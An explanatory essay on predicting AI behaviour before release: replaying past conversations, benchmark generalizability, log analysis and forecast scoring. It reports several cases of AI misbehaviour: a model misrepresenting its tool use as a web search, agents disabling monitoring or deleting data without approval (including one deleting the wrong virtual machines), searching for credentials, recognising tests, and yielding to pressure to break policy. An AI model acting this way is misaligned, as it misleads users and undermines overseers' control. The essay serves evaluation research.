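Calculator hacking accounts for the largest error. A model does this when it uses its web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The budget planner who wants 18% of 2,450 would get the right number but be misled about where it came from. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found it by running its audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so a simulation before release would have exposed a fault that the company had no test for.

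That is the best evidence for the search step, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, so they can't estimate how many the audit would miss. The counting step badly underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, forecasting a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. GPT-5.2's actual rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85% when the rate had more than tripled.

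Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors, perhaps because these releases were all fairly similar. A new tool or a much more capable model could change people's requests far more, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work. They also found that, for a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during that time, which may explain some of the variation. Replaying only the most recent conversations would probably work better than sampling from a longer period, as the study did.

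### Behaviour too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour that occurs at that rate will appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, and 37% of such samples won't contain it.

Larger samples catch more failures but can still miss rare ones. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If people held a billion conversations with the model, it would happen about 100 times. That could matter enormously if the failure were detailed help with a weapon rather than a slightly rude reply. OpenAI acknowledges that hard prompts and deliberate attacks are still needed to test for rare, severe failures.

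As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliberately include more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then give each of them less weight in the final count. If risky conversations make up 1% of use but half of the sample, for example, a failure in one of them would get a fiftieth of its usual weight. This could make rare failures measurable, but only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky. It would still miss failures that no past conversation could provoke.

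### Replaying the work of agents

Chats are easy to replay because they are mostly text. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the result of each command. In the paper's test, GPT-5.5 redid the last part of tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to GPT-5.4, from a set of about 120,000. A judge saw the real and simulated versions side by side and had to pick the real one. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated version half the time. At first it did so only 11.6% of the time.

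The researchers then gave the simulating model more to work with:

- the record of the original task, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any temporary fault
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier commands and their results
- permission to read, but not change, network services

With all four, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time. This figure may make the simulator look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had refined it over eight rounds against the same judge, though they also strengthened the judge during that process. In later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated version 42% of the time for Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Those simulations are still good, but the judge did a little better than it would have by guessing.

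### Does a replay look like a test?

GPT-5.2 rarely recognised replayed chats as tests. When the researchers showed it finished conversations and asked whether each came from a test, it classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests, including SWE-bench and a set of mathematics problems. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for homework help.

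The result is less clear for newer models working as agents. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Several models produced the original work, so this comparison partly reflects differences between models. But Sol and Astra worked on the same simulated tasks, and Astra's rate was more than three times Sol's. If this continues, replays could gradually lose one of their main advantages.

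### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) relies on it more. Based on conversations with GPT-5.5, it forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise by about 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health will fall by about as much, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also forecasts about 30% fewer false claims of having finished work.

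These forecasts compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's actual rates. If the simulation halves every rate, the halving cancels out:

simulated change = (½ × new rate) ÷ (½ × old rate) = new rate ÷ old rate

The method works only if the fault affects both models equally. OpenAI also accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm for each category and did not adjust for testing many of them. With 20 categories, about two would seem to change even if none did.

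OpenAI tested the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for dishonest and similar behaviour. This measures only the simulation's error, since neither the model nor the users had changed.

In the card, OpenAI does not check the forecasts it published for GPT-5.5 in April. It says it had changed its method too much for a fair comparison to be feasible, and that it will make such checks a priority for future cards. The changes may have been large. In April OpenAI forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would count as harassment. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it reported no significant change in harassment between the two models. A forecast that nobody can check loses much of its advantage over an ordinary test score, so a developer that improves its method would need to keep running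 the old version until it has checked the old forecasts.

OpenAI roughly checked its forecast for agents. In simulations of its employees' coding work, seriously unwanted actions, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without approval, were more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real work inside the company, though it gives no figures for them. In one real case, a user let Sol delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

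Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that many of OpenAI's observations of Sol overstepping its instructions came from deployment simulation, so the method gave a useful warning before release. But that warning was about agents doing ordinary engineering work. It could not predict how often a large group of agents would overstep theirs in a very hard cybersecurity test, as in that month's attack on Hugging Face.

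For Astra, OpenAI ran the simulation on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. The monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. With so few cases, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 69% because of sampling error alone. Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, even though fewer of its runs were flagged overall. OpenAI presents these results as evidence about use inside the company, where the tasks and users differ from those outside it.

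### What outsiders can do with public conversations

All of these results come from OpenAI and depend most on private conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public substitute. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered its million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats anonymously.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared how often the models misbehaved with the actual rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. An outsider using WildChat would have correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Such forecasts can help spot large problems, but they are too imprecise to determine whether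 a new model is slightly safer than the last.

Developers also generally don't show outsiders a model's full reasoning, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to recognise without it. When the grader could not read the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat's age and content limit it more. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. They found much larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use, so old conversations can expose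 a new fault.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies, which can't share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, which uses invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

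The close agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday faults may indicate how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may also mostly reflect everyday faults. They also acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share the same bias.

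Sheahan and Carroll had no real rates for the other companies' models to compare with the WildChat results, so the 2.44-fold error applies only to OpenAI's models. WildChat may suit those models unusually well because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test public conversations against their own private records.

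## How can one judge how far an evaluation generalises?

Forecasting behaviour by replaying past conversations requires a large store of them. Most people who rely on an evaluation have only a published result and must decide how far it applies to their own work.

It helps to begin with a complete claim, which specifies the tasks, the system, the users and the outcome. An example is "this agent, in this scaffold and instructed by our engineers, writes repairs that our reviewers accept for 60% of the faults our customers report". "The model is good at mathematics" leaves all of these open, so readers may assume it covers whatever they need the model for.

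*Measuring what Matters*, the Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks, uses AIME as an example. This American mathematics competition forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score supports the claim that a model solves competition problems, but it wouldn't predict how the model does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

### How seldom benchmarks support their claims

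The reviewers searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. They used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, then had 29 experts read the rest.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
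| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even the 53.4% is generous, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. The experts' judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

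The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and it can't show whether practice has improved since 2024. Agent benchmarks have become harder, but *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) says it is still unclear how performance on them translates to real jobs, because their makers have mostly added complexity, longer tasks and more difficult environments.

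### Splitting the differences between scores by source

If one model beats another by ten points, a buyer who plans to use a different scaffold on different tasks can use generalizability theory to estimate how much of that lead would last. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out the theory in 1972.

The theory splits the variance of scores, a measure of how widely they spread, by source. Testers run several models on the same tasks in several scaffolds, and a statistical model then estimates four variances:

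- V(model): lasting differences between models, averaged over scaffolds and tasks like those tested
- V(model × scaffold): differences that arise because some models suit particular scaffolds
- V(model × task): differences that arise because some models suit particular tasks
- V(error): everything left over, including luck in a single run

If *s* is the number of scaffolds and *t* the number of tasks, then:

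generalizability coefficient = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(model × task)/t + V(error)/(s × t)]

A coefficient of 1 means that all the measured differences between models would last, and 0 means that none would. The table uses invented variances of 40, 30, 200 and 400, in the order of the list. The last column assumes that every source of variation is normally distributed. Guessing would score 50% in that column.

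| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Coefficient | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.57 | 77% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.75 | 83% |

Using ten times as many tasks barely raises the coefficient, because the variance of 30 from the match between model and scaffold stays the same. With a single scaffold, the coefficient cannot exceed 40 ÷ (40 + 30), or 0.57. Adding two scaffolds raises it far more than adding 900 tasks, and requires less than a third as many runs.

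Actual benchmarks show the same pattern. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* applied this formula to nine agent benchmarks and found coefficients between 0.15 and 0.84. Unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have raised these by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the coefficient would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

For products that combine a model with a fixed scaffold, the coefficients were between 0.94 and 0.99, so a buyer who will use exactly the product tested can trust a ranking much more than someone comparing the underlying models. But the figures for models are rough, because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds.

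The same analysis can reduce the cost of testing. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs over $47,000. According to the study's projections, running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still rank models across varied work with a coefficient of about 0.71. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75.

### What the coefficient leaves out

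The coefficient measures how well a test ranks models, so it is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers every model's score equally. The index of dependability is stricter because it also counts those shifts, which makes it the better measure for someone who needs the score itself to be accurate. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, reports both.

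Suppose scaffold differences that affect all models equally add a variance of 50 to the invented example. With one scaffold and 100 tasks, the result falls from 0.53 to 0.32, even before counting differences in task difficulty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* likewise found absolute scores much less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks.

Neither measure covers types of task that weren't sampled. If all the tasks are well-described Python bugs, a coefficient of 0.99 is no evidence about vague customer complaints. A high coefficient also doesn't rule out bad grading or contamination. If one model has seen most of the answers in training, its advantage appears across tasks and scaffolds, so the formula counts it as a lasting difference between models.

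Model rankings can easily change on new kinds of task. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on six types of work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on single-step text tasks, at 99.2%, but on text tasks that required several steps and tools it scored 65.0%, behind GPT-6.1 Sol's 71.3%.

Safety rankings can be even less stable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models in four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. About 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and badly on another. The coefficient was 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58 in three alternative analyses, and all three intervals included zero. With only five models, this is weak evidence about safety tests in general, but the results don't support calling any of them "the safest".

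### Predicting success from what a task demands

Describing all tasks in the same terms is one way to extend an evaluation to tasks that nobody has sampled. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates questions on 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or more. Some scales cover thinking, such as logical reasoning, some cover knowledge, such as natural science, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A question with ten easy additions, for example, needs no more mathematical skill than a question with one, but it takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes. A separate figure gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

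The guide for each scale describes each level and gives three example questions for it. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

They then ran 15 language models on the questions and trained a separate predictor for each model. The predictor learns which combinations of ratings the model tends to fail on. Suppose a model usually answers questions correctly up to level 4 in natural science but only up to level 2 in quantitative reasoning. If a new chemistry question needs level 3 in both, the predictor should give the model a low chance of success, and the ratings would show that the calculation is the likely problem. A benchmark average would give every question the same chance of success.

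The researchers used AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the predictions separated questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. The researchers also trained a language model to predict success from a question's text. It matched the ratings-based predictor on familiar tasks, but its AUC dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the ratings-based predictor.

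Predicted success rates for new benchmarks were off by only about 4 percentage points on average. This could help a company reweight a benchmark score for its own mix of work. The company could rate a sample of past requests and predict the success rate on each, without sorting them into a few crude types.

But the questions were all text, and very few resembled an agent's work. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the most accurate of the 15 models. On new benchmarks, the AUC fell most for models that reason before answering, as today's leading models do. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. That is plausible, since o1 answered 84% of the set correctly, but only a test with harder questions could confirm it.

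Nature published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, and other researchers have reused its ratings. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to predict, before a model answers, whether it will fail.

Agents are harder to predict. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that a coding task's description is not enough to predict how hard the task is. Adding the state of the code, the tests and the known solution all improved the prediction, but a company with an unfixed bug has no known solution to supply. The method also can't handle a completely new agent, because it identifies each model and scaffold only by name, not by measurable properties.

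*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicts a task's difficulty before any agent attempts it, using a much larger record of 5,230 tasks and 497 combinations of model and scaffold. The record averages only 1.2 attempts per agent and task, so it contains little information about how consistently an agent succeeds.

### Reading what the agent did

All these methods take the recorded successes and failures as correct. To check them, somebody has to read the logs, which record an agent's instructions, actions, tool results and final answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend four steps:

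1. Decide what to look for. Someone searching for deleted databases can tolerate false alarms, which are quick to dismiss, but can't afford to miss a case.
2. Check that the logs are complete. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing its instructions.
3. Label the behaviour according to written criteria. A language model can do most of this, but people should check a sample that played no part in refining the criteria.
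4. Compare the labels with the results. If agents cheat almost exclusively in runs they fail, cheating hardly inflates the score.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. The researchers had 13 models attempt each task five times and counted a task as solved only if all five attempts passed. The average score was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the sound ones, which implies 1.6% on the faulty ones.

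That is strong evidence that the benchmark understated what the models could do, and another research group had independently found many of the same faults. However, Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, which makes faults that lower scores easier to find than faults that let bad work pass.

The logs also showed differences between models that did not appear in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

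Liu and colleagues used logs to look for undeserved passes. Fixed rules flagged suspicious scores, such as points for an empty answer, and a model from a different family checked them against the log. The audit removed 143 scores from 9,218 runs, about 1.6%. It could only catch undeserved credit that the rules flagged, and it could not restore points that a grader had wrongly withheld.

Careful human labelling is expensive. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), labelling took about 500 hours, worth roughly $24,500 at $49 an hour. Some coding logs ran to 180 turns. Even so, two groups of annotators disagreed on almost 10% of the criteria.

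Using language models to read the logs costs less but creates another grader that can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. This is convincing for narrow questions, such as whether the agent edited the grader's files, but less so for broad ones, such as whether a customer received good service. Im's judge, for example, was very consistent but passed nearly every policy violation.

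Log analysis can't uncover reasoning that a model never wrote down, or show what would happen in situations outside the test. Outsiders often have no logs to read. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release their logs, with controlled access where privacy or trade secrets are at stake.

### Field trials and scored forecasts

In a field trial, people use the system for their own work, preferably with the users or the jobs assigned at random. A trial can detect vague instructions, slow reviews and misplaced trust together, as the medical trial did when exam questions failed to predict how well people would do with a chatbot. Trials are poor at detecting rare harms, and they miss any work that people keep out of the trial.

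Trials are also expensive. In METR's trial of early 2025, the programmers' pay alone would come to about $74,000, for 246 two-hour tasks at $150 an hour. By the time a trial ends, the model it tested may be out of date. A company can run a smaller version by giving the agent 100 randomly chosen jobs and having its usual reviewers judge the results. This would measure the share of acceptable work to within about 10 percentage points, but without a comparison group it wouldn't show whether the agent saved anyone time.

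Scored forecasts test whether the developer understands its own system. Chan, writing for the research organisation GovAI, proposes "prediction evaluations". In his main example, a regulator receives a model and the developer's test results, then designs a new set of tests. The developer cannot run these tests but must predict whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator then runs the tests and scores the predictions. If the predictions are poor, the regulator can demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

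Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding. That standard is too easy to meet when most answers are the same. If a model succeeds on 90% of the new tasks, a developer who always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything. It is better to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, as Chan also suggests.

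*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that would suit such a group. People read a short description of a model and a test, then spend two or three minutes estimating the model's score without searching for anything.

Chan proposes measuring how well a developer can predict the results of further tests, but those tests may still differ from ordinary use. To extend this proposal, developers could file forecasts before release, such as the number of unauthorised deletions per 100,000 tasks, and an independent judge could score them afterwards. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 came close to this, but OpenAI scored them itself.

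Writing down a forecast takes almost no effort, but scoring it after release requires a fixed definition of the behaviour and access to private records of use. Forecasts can expose overconfidence, but not a fault that nobody thought to forecast. Penalties can also distort forecasts. If regulators punish developers more for underestimating a dangerous ability than for overestimating it, as Chan thinks they might, developers will have a reason to overestimate every time.

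Chan also raises the objection that a developer could run more tests instead of making predictions. For a single release, that may be the better use of money. A record of predictions becomes more useful over several releases, because it shows how much to trust the developer's next safety claim.

### Audit trails for leaderboards

Buyers who rely on a leaderboard need to know how its makers checked the tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests impose, what the makers did about leaked answers, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part.

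OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro fall short of this standard. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can calculate a model's score on only the tasks OpenAI judged sound.

Companies provide even less information about their private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal software benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't explain what the tasks were or how it had vetted them, so a buyer can't tell what the scores measure, even if they are accurate.

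Checking whether test problems leaked into the training data can make a large difference. Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the programming problems most and least like their training data. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier.

Audit trails can reveal broken tests and probable leaks, but they don't show whether the tasks resemble the reader's own. They also require many hours of expert review. A public list of hidden requirements could end up in the next model's training data, but controlled access, which Kirgis and colleagues suggest for logs, would reduce that risk.

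### "Our agent resolves 80% of software issues"

Suppose a developer makes this claim at a launch, and a company is deciding whether to buy the agent. All the answers below are invented.

*What was tested?* The developer used 500 well-described issues from popular open-source Python projects, so the claim should be limited to issues of that kind rather than "software issues" in general. The margin of error, about 3.5 points either way, has the same limit. The agent also scores 80% on the 125 issues that are newer than its training data, so contamination probably explains little of the result.

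*How was it graded?* Automated tests decided whether each repair passed, so "resolves" means "passes the tests for". The company's reviewers read 50 randomly chosen passing repairs and would merge 35 of them, which suggests that about 30% of passing repairs would need more work.

*What scaffold was used?* The developer used the scaffold it sells but allowed five times as many tokens as customers get. At the company's request, the developer repeats the test with the customers' limit and gets the same score. If the developer had refused, the company would have had no score for the product it can buy.

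A success rate depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Here the agent had four attempts at each issue, and the developer counted the issue as resolved if any of them passed. The company has no ready-made tests to pick out the good attempt, so it needs the success rate for a single attempt. If attempts at the same issue are independent, an 80% rate over four attempts could correspond to a single-attempt rate anywhere from 33% to 80%. The developer reports that the actual single-attempt rate is 65%. If reviewers would merge 70% of those repairs, about 46% of first attempts would be usable.

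*What did people do?* The developer's staff had installed each project and its tests beforehand, and nobody helped during the runs. The company would have to prepare its own systems in the same way, which its engineers expect to take two weeks.

*What would change in use?* The company sorts its recent issues and finds that 40% resemble those in the benchmark. The other 60% are vague or involve several systems, and the developer has no results for issues like these. The agent would produce usable repairs for about 18% of the company's issues if it failed on all of that 60%, and 78% if it succeeded on all of them.

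The company can narrow that range with a pilot. It gives the agent 100 randomly chosen issues from the harder group, and reviewers accept 30 of the repairs. Combined with the results for the easier issues, this gives an estimate of about 36% usable repairs overall.

In the earlier example, an engineer took 5 minutes to describe a fault, 15 to check the repair and 60 to do the job by hand if the agent failed. At the advertised success rate of 80%, the average job would take 32 minutes. At 36%, it would take about 58, two minutes less than without the agent, and the company would still have to pay for the agent and the two weeks of preparation. It might do better to use the agent only for well-described issues, where the average job would take about 53 minutes.
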